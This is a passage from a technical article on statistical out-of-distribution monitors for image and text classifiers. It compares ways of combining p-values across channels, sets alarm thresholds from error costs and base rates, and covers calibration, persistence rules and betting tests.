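| Any-channel | 78.7% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| 3-of-4 | 15.3% | 38.1% | 81.0% |
| Summed z-score | 44.2% | 68.3% | 91.2% |
| Fisher's method | 71% | 79% | 89% |

The summed z-score is the most powerful test when all channels move equally, because it is then the likelihood ratio test. When only one channel moves, the other three add noise to the sum. Fisher's method does well in all three columns. One tiny p-value can make its statistic large, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, and the statistic also includes smaller contributions from the other channels.

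That doesn't make it the best method in general. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) shows that each standard method is the most powerful test for some kind of departure from the null hypothesis. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) cites a 1973 proof by Littell and Folks that Fisher's method is asymptotically optimal. But that result concerns tests whose evidence keeps accumulating, and a monitor often has to evaluate a single image.

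Both thresholds depend on the channels being independent. If every pair of the four channels has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of S is 1.58 instead of 1, and the summed z-score rejects 15 percent of ordinary inputs. If the four channels are copies of one detector, Fisher's method rejects 14 percent.

Fisher's method uses the product of the n p-values, which is their geometric mean raised to the n-th power. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, show that multiplying this mean by e ≈ 2.72 gives a valid p-value under any dependence. For four channels, the smallest sufficient factor is 2.66. The usual 5 percent threshold corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.144, so in the worst case Fisher's method would reject 2.66 × 0.144, or 38 percent, of ordinary inputs.

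A designer can avoid this by calibrating the pooled score directly on held-out images, as with the smallest p-value. This corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't restore the lost power. At a correlation of 0.5, the recalibrated summed z-score detects 60 percent of inputs on which all four channels move by 1.5 standard deviations, down from 91 percent with independent channels, because correlated channels provide overlapping evidence.

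### The harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination

Two newer methods are much less sensitive to correlation. The *harmonic mean p-value* is

H = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + ... + 1/pₙ).

A p-value of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the denominator and one of 0.5 adds only 2, so the smallest p-values dominate. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, shows that a small H is itself approximately a p-value. Comparing H directly with 0.05 gives slightly too many false alarms, so the threshold for ten tests should be 0.040. Wilson (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, acknowledges that such thresholds formally assume independent tests, though they are fairly robust to dependence. To guarantee the false-alarm rate under any dependence, Vovk and Wang multiply the harmonic mean by a factor, which is 2.32 for four p-values and lowers the 5 percent threshold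 to 0.0215.

The *Cauchy combination* converts each p-value to a value from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and averages the results:

T = (1/n) Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π), with combined p-value 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

The average of standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy if the variables are either independent or identical copies, so the formula is exact at both extremes. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, prove that between these extremes it becomes accurate as the level gets smaller, whatever the correlations, provided every pair of underlying scores is jointly normal. Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, extend the result to six other families of dependence.

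The table below gives each method's combined p-value for two images, one with a single odd channel and one that is slightly odd on all four. A smaller p-value is more suspicious.

| Method | p = 0.004, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | p = 0.03, 0.035, 0.04, 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| Simes | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Cauchy | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Fisher | 0.055 | 0.0009 |
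| Summed z-score | 0.092 | 0.0002 |

The harmonic mean and Cauchy methods behave like a slightly improved any-channel rule. Fisher's method and the summed z-score would both accept the first image at the 5 percent level, but they give the second a much smaller p-value than the other methods do. The last two entries also fit a rule of thumb quoted in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), that Stouffer's method gives a smaller result than Fisher's when the individual p-values are similar. These two small values depend on the channels being independent. If the four channels were near copies, the second image would amount to one p-value of about 0.04, close to the harmonic mean and Cauchy results.

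Liu and Xie developed their test for genetics, where it screened 15,279 genes in about ten seconds. Three competing tests needed nearly 12 days of simulation to account for the correlations. A monitor with a few channels gains little from this speed, because recalibrating any of the methods on a few thousand images takes little computation.

With the Cauchy combination, a single channel that looks exceptionally normal can cancel a strong alarm, because a p-value of 0.004 adds 80 to the sum while one of 0.999 subtracts 318. A conformal p-value can equal exactly 1, which makes the Cauchy sum minus infinity. The summed z-score has the same problem, so the designer has to cap such values when using either method. Fisher's method and the harmonic mean don't need a cap, because a p-value of 1 adds nothing to Fisher's total and only 1 to the harmonic mean's denominator.

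### Movements that cancel

The same kind of cancellation makes a plain sum fail in the example from Magesh and colleagues, where one score rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. A larger shift doesn't help. If the scores move by +3 and −3 and each method has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the sum still detects only 5 percent of shifted inputs, while the any-channel rule detects 85 percent. Fisher's method detects about 74 percent, because the falling score can at worst add nothing to its total.

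Magesh and colleagues concede that the sum does better when both scores rise by 1. It then detects 41 percent of shifted inputs, compared with 31 percent for the any-channel rule. They argue for separate tests because a designer without prior information can't know which of these situations to expect. This argument is good against the plain sum but much weaker against Fisher's method.

### A broken correlation

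Some inputs have a normal score on every channel but a very unusual combination of scores. Suppose the scores for entropy and edge content measure how far each quantity lies below its average. On ordinary images the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, because a plain scene lowers both quantities and a busy scene raises both. If blur removes the edges from a busy scene but leaves its many shades of grey, the image scores −1 for entropy and +1 for edge content.

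A score of +1 on edge content is too common to trigger an alarm, since about one ordinary image in six scores that high or higher. An image that scores +1 on edge content and −1 on the other channel triggers neither alarm, so the any-channel and all-channel rules both accept it. Its scores sum to 0, the most normal value possible.

The Mahalanobis distance, which works for the scores of separate channels as well as for a layer's activations, takes the correlation into account. For two standardised scores x and y with correlation ρ, the squared distance is

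D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²).

For the blurred image, this gives (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. If the scores are jointly normal, an ordinary image exceeds a given D² with probability e^(−D²/2), which is 5 percent at 5.99 and about 1 in 22,000 at 20, so the monitor easily rejects the blurred image. An image that scores +1 on both channels has a D² of only 1.05, because that combination is common among ordinary images.

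The same thing can happen to a whole stream. Suppose a fault removes the correlation between the scores but leaves the distribution of each score unchanged. With every rule calibrated to 5 percent false alarms on ordinary images, the Mahalanobis distance detects 46 percent of the faulty images. The any-channel rule detects about 7 percent, the summed z-score 1.2 percent and the all-channel rule 0.6 percent. Recalibrating the last three keeps their false alarm rates correct, but they still don't measure the correlation.

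The drawback of the joint distance is that it is equally sensitive to shifts in every direction, including those in which scores become more normal. In the four-channel example with independent channels, it detects 66 percent of shifts in each of the three columns of the earlier table, and would detect the same share of any other shifts of length 3. Fisher's method detects more in each of those columns.

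### Combining every layer of a network

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, pool the evidence from an entire image network. Each layer of such a network produces many *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Their detector, MaSF, works in three steps for a given class, such as "horse":

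1. It reduces each feature map to its largest value and compares this with the values for training images of the class. Unusually high and unusually low values both give a small p-value.
2. Within each layer, it combines these p-values with the Simes statistic and ranks the result against the training images again, which gives one p-value per layer.
3. It combines the layers with Fisher's statistic and ranks the result against held-out images of the class.

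The second step keeps a layer with many feature maps from dominating the total. The third step avoids the need for Fisher's chi-squared distribution, which would be wrong here because the layers are correlated.

The final p-value is valid for a known class, but a monitor doesn't know the true class of a new image. Haroush and colleagues offer two solutions. One computes a p-value for every class and flags the image only if the largest is at or below α. This is an intersection-union test, like Berger's for upholstery fabric, so it needs no correction for the number of classes. The other tests only the network's predicted class. Its false alarm rate can be as high as the network's error rate plus α times the network's accuracy. For a network with 95 percent accuracy, that limit is 9.75 percent at α = 0.05.

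The benchmark results use the predicted class. They cover 18 pairings of a network, its training data and an out-of-distribution dataset, with the threshold set to give a 5 percent false alarm rate. The table shows the average detection rate for some of the combinations tested.

| Across layers | Within a layer | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | 96.4% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% |
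| Simes | Simes | 95.3% |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1% |
| Best single layer | Simes | 64.7% |

Haroush and colleagues chose the top combination after seeing these results, so its one-point lead over the next two may be partly luck. Its lead of more than 30 points over a single layer is far too large to explain that way. In its worst pairing, MaSF still detected 83.7 percent, while a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance within layers fell to 41.9 percent. Haroush and colleagues suspect that the Mahalanobis detector had too few images to estimate its large covariance matrices. A small monitor with four channels has only ten variances and covariances to estimate, so this is much less of a concern.

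Fisher's method works well across layers, which suggests that out-of-distribution images affect many layers at once. Haroush and colleagues suggest that Simes' method works well within a layer either because only a few feature maps react or because the maps are strongly correlated. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. When they kept only a random tenth of the feature maps, average detection fell only from 96.4 to 95.2 percent, which would be surprising if just a few maps reacted.

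The guarantee doesn't cover these benchmark runs, because the team followed earlier work in using training images for the final step. They report that detection barely changed when they repeated the procedure with held-out images.

### Combining scores from contrastive learning

Reehorst and Schniter (2025) compared the pooling methods in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. Reehorst and Schniter used networks trained in this and related ways to compute six scores for each of four rotations of the image, then combined the resulting 24 scores.

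They also propose a pooling rule of their own, a generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT). It assumes that a shift raises every score by at least a small amount ε, and estimates the size of each increase from the image itself. With scores arranged so that larger means more unusual, a channel with z-score z contributes

z²/2 if z is at least ε, and εz − ε²/2 otherwise.

They set ε to 0.25. A channel at +3 then adds 4.5 to the total, while one at −3 subtracts only 0.78, so opposite movements no longer cancel.

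The table shows average detection rates. In the first two columns, the foreign images come from other datasets and the false alarm rate is 5 percent. In the third, the network learned nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and had to flag the tenth. This is much harder, so Reehorst and Schniter allowed 25 percent false alarms.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on SVHN | One class left out |
|---|---|---|---|
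| GLRT | 86.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |
| Fisher | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Summed z-score | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Simes | 80.1% | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Bonferroni | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |

Pooling clearly beat the any-channel rules on inputs from other datasets, by about seven points when the network was trained on CIFAR-10. With one class left out, the advantage disappeared on average, but results varied widely between classes. The summed z-score detected 84.8 percent of dogs, compared with 69.5 percent for Bonferroni. For cars, Bonferroni did better, detecting 41.5 percent compared with 33.0 percent for the summed z-score.

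The cars look like a real case of Magesh and colleagues' counterexample. Reehorst and Schniter list the AUROC of all six scores for the unrotated image. For cars, the best score reached 77 percent, but three were below 50 percent, which means they rated the unfamiliar cars as more normal than the familiar classes. Any method that adds evidence across all the scores lets the misleading ones offset the useful one.

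Weak channels can also lower detection when the evidence is pooled. In the left-out-class task, the GLRT detected 80.3 percent with only the four versions of the strongest score, about five points more than with all 24 scores. Reehorst and Schniter describe the choice of scores as an open problem.

### A combination learned from examples

A designer can also train a model to combine the channels instead of choosing a formula. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues did this in *COOD* (2024) for software that identifies plants and animals in photographs. They computed 19 measures for each image and trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to tell in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. Such a model can learn that one measure matters only in combination with another, which a fixed sum cannot capture.

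On iNaturalist 2018, a collection covering 8,142 species, COOD detected 83.3 percent of photographs that showed no organism. A common baseline, which uses the network's highest class probability, detected 54.3 percent. With a network for Norwegian vertebrates, COOD detected 65.7 percent of vertebrates from species not found in Norway, compared with 28.7 percent for the baseline.

Hogeweg and colleagues give these figures at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but they count only images that the network classified correctly. The iNaturalist network misclassified about 40 percent of its in-distribution images. When those images are included, COOD rejected about 4.9 percent of in-distribution images and the baseline about 5.0 percent. The comparison is still fair, but the loss of availability is nearly five times the stated 1 percent.

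The more serious objection is that the forest may have learned to recognise the particular shifts in its training data. Hogeweg and colleagues trained it on about 80 percent of each out-of-distribution collection and tested it on the rest. Its training data therefore included thousands of photographs without organisms from the same source as those in the test. A test of how it handles an unexpected shift would have to use a completely different collection from those used in training. Haroush and colleagues excluded detectors tuned on out-of-distribution data from their comparison for a similar reason, warning that such tuning can lead to poor results on other shifts.

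In Hogeweg and colleagues' analysis, the measures that contributed most differed between datasets. The forest relied most on a class probability for two of the networks and on distances to the nearest training images for the third. This raises some concern that a forest trained to detect one kind of shift might give little weight to the measure that would reveal another.

This objection concerns power only, because a designer can still limit false alarms by calibrating the forest's output on held-out in-distribution images.

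## Choosing the significance level

The comparisons so far held the overall level at 5 or 10 percent, mostly because earlier experiments had used those figures. These levels are fine for ranking detectors but poor defaults for a detector in use. A landing monitor that checks 15 frames a second at a level of 5 percent would reject 45 good frames a minute. A sensible level depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how often shifts occur, how fast inputs arrive and how much calibration data the designer has.

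### Deriving the level from costs

Suppose the monitor has computed its scores for an image and has to decide. Let q be the probability, given those scores, that the image is out-of-distribution. A rejection is a mistake with probability 1 − q and then costs C_F, the cost of a false alarm, such as an aborted landing. An acceptance is a mistake with probability q and then costs C_M, the cost of a miss. Rejecting is cheaper on average when (1 − q)C_F is less than qC_M, which means

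q/(1 − q) > C_F/C_M.

The monitor should reject when the odds of a shift exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should reject when those odds exceed 1 to 1,000.

C_M is an average over shifted inputs, so it is usually far below the cost of an accident. If the network overlooks a person in 1 in 50 foggy images, and someone is on the pad in 1 in 20 landings, only 1 in 1,000 missed shifts leads to an accident.

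The odds that an input is shifted are the base odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The base odds are the odds before the monitor scores the image, for example 1 to 999 if one input in 1,000 is shifted. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed score is for a shifted input than for an ordinary one. A p-value can't replace this ratio because it depends only on how ordinary inputs score.

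As an example, take a single channel with standard normal scores and a shift that adds 3. The likelihood ratio of a score s is then e^(3s − 4.5). With one shifted input in 1,000, the cheapest thresholds are:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Level | Power | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.12% | 49% | 29% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 1.4% |
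| 10,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 99% | 0.4% |

The customary 5 percent level would be right here if a miss were about 650 times as bad as a false alarm. Few designers know this ratio that precisely, but they can calculate the ratio their chosen level implies and decide whether they would defend it.

The base rate matters as much as the ratio C_M/C_F, because the threshold depends only on the product of that ratio and the base odds. If shifts are a hundred times rarer than assumed, a designer who considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should use the threshold in the first row instead of the third. This change lowers the significance level from 6.7 to 0.12 percent and the power from 93 to 49 percent.

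### Base rates and true alarms

When shifts are rare, most alarms are false, and using several channels without correcting their significance levels makes this much worse. Suppose a monitor with ten independent channels, each tested at the 5 percent level, receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are shifted. At a power of 95 percent, it catches 950 of them. Its overall false alarm rate is 40.1 percent, so it flags about 401,000 ordinary inputs, and only 0.24 percent of its alarms are true.

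At an overall level of 1 percent and the same power, the monitor raises 9,990 false alarms, and 8.7 percent of all its alarms are true. For half of its alarms to be true, the level would have to be about 0.1 percent.

Assuming that power stays at 95 percent favors the stricter monitor. With ten channels and an overall significance level of 1 percent, each channel is tested at a level of about 0.1 percent. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift confined to one channel must then move that channel's mean score by about 4.7 standard deviations to be detected 95 percent of the time.

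A low share of true alarms isn't necessarily a reason to tighten the level. In the cost table, when a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, more than 98 percent of the best policy's alarms are false. This may be acceptable if a simpler function takes over automatically, but it is harder to accept if a person has to respond. If an operator learns that almost every alarm is false and therefore acts on only half of them, the effective power falls from 95 to 47.5 percent.

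### Dividing the level among channels

A Bonferroni correction lets the designer divide the overall significance level unequally among the detectors, but it doesn't determine the shares. The aim is to choose shares that minimize the harm from missed shifts.

Suppose two faults each shift a different channel by 3 standard deviations, and the overall significance level is 1 percent. If each channel gets 0.5 percent, the monitor detects either fault 66.4 percent of the time. If the first fault is nine times as frequent as the second and missing either does equal harm, the best split gives the first fault's channel 0.9 percent and the other 0.1 percent. The monitor then detects the frequent fault 73.7 percent of the time and the rare one 46.4 percent, which raises the average detection rate over all faults from 66.4 to 71.0 percent.

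The gain is modest because thresholds change slowly with the significance level. Halving a channel's level from 1 to 0.5 percent raises its threshold only from 2.33 to 2.58.

The size of the shift also matters, and a larger shift can call for a smaller share of the significance level. If the second fault moves its channel by 6 standard deviations, that channel still detects 98.9 percent of cases at a level of only 0.01 percent. The designer can then give almost the whole 1 percent to the first channel, which detects its fault 74.9 percent of the time. A very good channel therefore needs little of the level, and a very poor one should also get little, because the channels in between benefit most from a larger share.

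### False alarms per hour

The significance level is a false alarm rate per input, but operators and passengers experience alarms per hour or per trip. At 10 inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour, a level of 0.1 percent produces 36 false alarms an hour.

| Level per input | False alarms per hour | Chance of at least one in a 30-second landing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 360 | 95% |
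| 0.1% | 36 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 3% |

The hourly averages are valid whether or not the frames are independent, but the last column assumes that they are. In real video, false alarms occur in clusters, so fewer landings contain false alarms than that column shows, and those that do contain several. If a typical cluster lasts ten frames, 36 rejected frames an hour would cause three or four interruptions an hour.

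A designer can also calculate the significance level from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. At 10 inputs a second, one false alarm a day corresponds to a level of about 0.0001 percent.

### Waiting for several frames

At such strict levels, a monitor that judges each frame separately would miss almost every shift. A common remedy is a *persistence requirement*, under which the system reacts only after the monitor flags several frames in a row. This works like an all-channel rule, with successive frames in place of channels.

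Suppose each frame independently has a 5 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, and the system reacts only after three alarms in a row. At 10 frames a second, it would react falsely about 4.3 times an hour, instead of rejecting 1,800 frames. A monitor that reacts to single frames would need a threshold of about 3.67 standard deviations to match that rate.

The price is delay. If a shifted frame raises an alarm with probability b, the average wait for m successive alarms is

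(1 − b^m)/((1 − b)b^m) frames.

With m = 3, the average wait is 3.7 frames for b = 0.9, 9.1 for b = 0.6, and 51.5 for b = 0.3. The table compares the average wait under the two policies when scores are normally distributed and both policies are set to 4.3 false reactions an hour.

| Shift in each frame | One frame above 3.67 | Three in a row above 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 21 frames | 7.9 frames |
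| 3 standard deviations | 4.0 frames | 3.6 frames |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.6 frames | 3.1 frames |

The persistence rule detects weak, lasting shifts sooner, because its looser threshold more than makes up for the wait. It detects strong shifts later, and it always misses a disturbance shorter than three frames, such as a flash of glare. A less strict requirement, such as three of the last five frames, recovers some of the lost speed for the same reason that the 3-of-4 rule did better than the all-channel rule.

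But neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, which can invalidate the calculation. As with two channels, a correlation of 0.9 raises the rate of double false alarms from 0.25 to 3.2 percent. A plain concrete pad that stays in view for ten seconds can cause false alarms for long enough to meet any short persistence requirement. The designer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on recorded drives or flights, not on shuffled images.

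### Tests with a bound for the whole run

Persistence lowers the rate of false alarms, but a long enough run will still produce one. A *betting test* limits the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

The test treats monitoring as a game in which a gambler bets against the claim that the inputs are in-distribution. The gambler starts with capital 1 and multiplies it at each input by a factor that depends on the new score. The bet has to be fair, meaning that if the input is in-distribution, the expected factor is 1 whatever came before. The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

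*Ville's inequality* states that a gambler who starts a fair game with a capital of 1 and can't go into debt has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If α is 0.05, for example, 1/α is 20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Because the game is fair, the expected capital can't exceed the initial 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, those outcomes alone would bring the expected capital above 1.

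A fair bet on a p-value can multiply the capital by κp^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves the capital, one of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.5, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. Two successive p-values of 0.01 therefore raise the capital from 1 to 57 and set off the alarm.

In a typical run, this bet loses about 40 percent of its capital on each ordinary input, so after a hundred of them almost nothing is left when a shift arrives. Leong avoids this with a *scan martingale*, which starts a new bet at every input, keeps the latest 50, and raises an alarm if the capital of any of them reaches a threshold. To allow for the 50 chances of a false alarm, the threshold is 50/α instead of 1/α, which at α = 0.05 raises it from 20 to 1,000.

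With 500 reference scores, a single score can multiply the capital by at most about 14, so an alarm takes at least three inputs. Restarting also weakens the guarantee. The sum over 50 gamblers covers a run of at most 50 inputs, so Leong presents the false alarm rate over longer runs as a measurement rather than a proven bound.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the bets are fair when nothing has shifted. If a dim frame makes the next frame likely to be dim too, the bets can win repeatedly without any shift. They are also slightly unfair if the designer has only estimated what ordinary scores look like. Leong simulated a betting test that compares scores with their in-distribution mean, with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5 percent. False alarms occurred in 0 to 0.8 percent of streams when the test used the true mean, 1.0 to 4.5 percent when it used a mean estimated from 500 scores, and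 0.2 to 2.2 percent when the estimate came from 2,000 scores.

### Controlling the share of false alarms across inputs

Some monitors don't have to flag inputs immediately. For example, a bank can collect a day's transactions, or a laboratory can screen a whole set of samples, before anyone acts. The designer can then limit the batch's false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

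The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied here with one p-value per input instead of one per channel. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with iα/m. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved that sharing a calibration set makes the p-values positively dependent in a way that keeps the procedure valid.

The effective significance level adapts to the batch, loosening when many inputs are shifted. If none are shifted, every alarm is false, and the procedure limits the probability of any alarm in the batch to α. This protects operators from the base-rate problem even if they don't know the base rate.

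The procedure needs a large calibration set, however. With a batch of 1,000 images, α = 0.10 and 1,000 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, but a lone image would need a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged. At least ten images have to outscore the entire calibration set before the procedure can flag any.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, object that the share of alarms that are false in a single batch can be well above α, and that the guarantee fails if someone relaxes α after seeing too few alarms. They instead propose a curve that, with a chosen probability such as 90 percent, lies above the true share at every threshold at once. The user can therefore look at the whole curve before picking a threshold.

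The upper limits rely on the fact that the ranks of in-distribution inputs among calibration scores follow a known joint distribution, whatever the detector. Repeatedly drawing and ranking random numbers on a computer therefore shows how many small p-values chance alone produces. On drug-target binding data, the limits stayed above the true share and were tighter than those from a standard inequality.

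Shifted inputs often cluster, for instance when attacks on a network come at certain hours. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses this by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem common. Weights learned from the test data would normally break the conformal guarantee, so the method pairs every test input with an extra in-distribution input and gives both the same weight. It then uses the extra inputs that look suspicious to estimate the number of false alarms.

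The estimate adds 1 to that number, as the conformal p-value does, so the method can't flag anything at α = 0.10 unless it flags at least ten inputs. This suits thousands of network connections much better than it suits a landing, where one bad frame may matter and the monitor can't wait for the rest of the batch.

### What the calibration set allows

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A Bonferroni monitor with K channels compares each p-value with α/K, so a channel can raise an alarm only if

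n + 1 ≥ K/α.

Four channels at an overall level of 5 percent need 79 calibration images, and eleven channels at 1 percent need 1,099. Limiting false alarms to one an hour at 10 inputs a second requires 143,999 images with four channels. Four hours of video at that rate contain that many frames, but fewer independent ones, so the recording would have to cover far more flights and weather conditions than one afternoon provides.

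Meeting the minimum makes an alarm possible, but the false alarm rate can still differ from the chosen level. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all calibration sets, and the designer has only one. With n = 1,000 and a level of 1 percent, the channel alarms when the new score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. That threshold is too high if the calibration images happen to include too many odd ones, and too low if they include too few.

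If the calibration inputs are independent and the scores are continuous, the realised false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution that doesn't depend on the detector. The table shows the range that contains this rate for 95 percent of calibration sets.

| Calibration inputs | Nominal level | Realised false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

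A designer who wants the realised false-alarm rate to stay below 1 percent for the calibration set in use can choose a lower nominal level as a margin against an unlucky sample. With 1,000 calibration inputs, placing the threshold at the fifth-highest score gives a nominal level of 0.5 percent and keeps the realised rate below 1 percent with about 97 percent confidence.

### When ordinary traffic changes

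A larger calibration set reduces sampling error, but the significance level will still be wrong if the set comes from the wrong population. Leong measured both sources of error in a monitor for text streams sent to safety classifiers.

The monitor uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with earlier reference scores. In each of 800 runs, it received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. It raised an alarm in every run, but in 106 of them it raised one before the shift or also raised one on a matching stream without any shift. The other 694 runs (86.8 percent) were clean detections. With the 100-score window, a clean detection took about 40 inputs on average.

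Leong set the alarm threshold by running 50 streams without a shift and taking the 97th percentile of each stream's highest test value. About 3 percent of harmless streams should then cause an alarm. The measured rates for the four classifiers were 2.0, 3.0, 8.0 and 9.5 percent.

With only 50 streams, the 97th percentile lies near the second- or third-highest value, and chance alone could put the actual false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent. Sampling noise could therefore explain the whole spread, although Leong did not test this. The calibration streams also overlapped with those used to measure false alarms, so the measured rates aren't fully independent evidence.

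The scan martingale used the same settings for all four classifiers and raised false alarms in 0 to 1 percent of streams, compared with 2 to 9.5 percent for the original monitor. However, its test streams were random draws from the same 500 scores that served as its reference, so they met its assumptions almost perfectly. Lowering the false alarm rate also reduced its power to detect shifts in some cases. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 20 percent of simulated traffic, the scan martingale detected the change in 13 percent of streams for the classifier Llama Guard, while the original monitor detected it in 97 percent.

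For the second problem, Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including general conversation, computer code and creative writing. The original monitor's false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent, because the test responds to any difference between score distributions, and safe creative writing gets different scores from safe everyday questions. Recalibrating on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent.

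A landing monitor would have the same difficulty if its calibration images came only from concrete pads and the operator later added grass ones. Correcting for the number of channels can't fix this. The designer has to calibrate on the inputs the system will receive, and check the false-alarm rate again when those inputs change.

Tests that accumulate small deviations may be more sensitive to shifts, but such changes may also affect them more. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test adds up each score's excess over a reference value and resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative. In another of Leong's simulations, it detected a stream with only 4 percent shifted inputs after about 930 inputs, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor needed 20 percent to detect a shift reliably. On the mixed harmless traffic, however, CUSUM's false alarm rate rose to nearly 100 percent in one run and barely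 changed in another, and Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

### Thresholds without examples of the threat

A calibration set doesn't need shifted inputs to control false alarms. Designers can add some to look for a threshold that balances false alarms and missed shifts. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps against a threat that the designer didn't foresee.

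They built 24 monitors for image classifiers, each with a single score. The monitors' task was to reject images that the network would misclassify, which is a different target from out-of-distribution images. Nine threats made such mistakes more common: three collections of unfamiliar images, three distortions such as blur, and three kinds of deliberate attack. For each threat, the team tuned the threshold on four sets of data:

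- ordinary images alone
- ordinary images and examples of the threat itself
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine.

Ordinary images alone are enough for tuning here because the network misclassifies some of them too.

Examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds. Without them, ordinary images alone did better than ordinary images plus the eight other threats, provided Dang and colleagues used a suitable measure of balance. Adding the actual threat to the other eight made no significant difference, presumably because the others outnumbered it. A varied collection of bad images is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which threat to expect. The team leaves open whether threats that closely resemble the expected one would help more.

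Their choice of measure had a large effect. When the team maximised the popular F1 score, which combines power with the share of alarms that are true, the chosen threshold rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments. This happens when a tuning set contains mostly bad inputs. If nine in ten are bad, rejecting everything catches all of them and 90 percent of the alarms are true, which gives an F1 score of 0.95.

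The alternative that worked best with ordinary images was the *g-mean*,

√(power × (1 − false alarm rate)).

Rejecting everything gives a g-mean of zero. The g-mean also does not depend on how common bad inputs are, so a lopsided tuning set does not distort it, but it omits information needed to weigh misses against false alarms. In the normal example with a shift of 3, the g-mean is always highest at a threshold of 1.50, which gives a significance level of 6.7 percent. If one input in 1,000 is shifted, this threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100,000 is shifted, a miss must be about 100,000 times as bad.

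Dang and colleagues also compared thresholds chosen by g-mean with the common threshold that accepts 95 percent of correct predictions. The g-mean thresholds scored better on measures that balance the two kinds of error, while the fixed 95 percent threshold gave fewer false alarms. Which threshold a particular system should use depends on how harmful each kind of error is for that system.

### Thresholds based on the model's accuracy

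SafeML, a monitoring method that compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data, bases its threshold on the model's performance. If the distance between the two distributions is slightly too large, the system can collect more data, and if it is much too large, it can hand over to a person. In the original method, users had to choose the batch size and threshold themselves. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for setting both.

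1. Calculate how many inputs the test needs to tell the training and test data apart with enough power, and add a margin.
2. Run the model on test data and measure the distance between the inputs it gets wrong and the training data. This gives the initial threshold.
3. Raise the threshold in small steps and record how often it flags batches that the model handles badly and batches that it handles well.
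4. Choose the step with an acceptable balance for the application.

One test used a driving simulator and a model that classifies drivers as safe, moderate or dangerous. The power calculation gave 91 inputs, and a safety factor of 1.3 raised this to about 120, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. A batch counted as good if the model classified 80 percent of its frames correctly, and as bad if it got all of them wrong.

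Three of the four distance measures had a usable threshold for moderate drivers, but the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous drivers. Even the result for moderate drivers is probably optimistic, because the experiment left out everything between the two extremes. A batch with 40 percent accuracy would be useless to most applications, but its distance might well fall below the threshold. The 120 frames also come from only four seconds of driving, so they carry less information than the 120 independent observations that a standard power calculation assumes.

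The batch size fixes the delay as well. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres while the monitor collects one batch.

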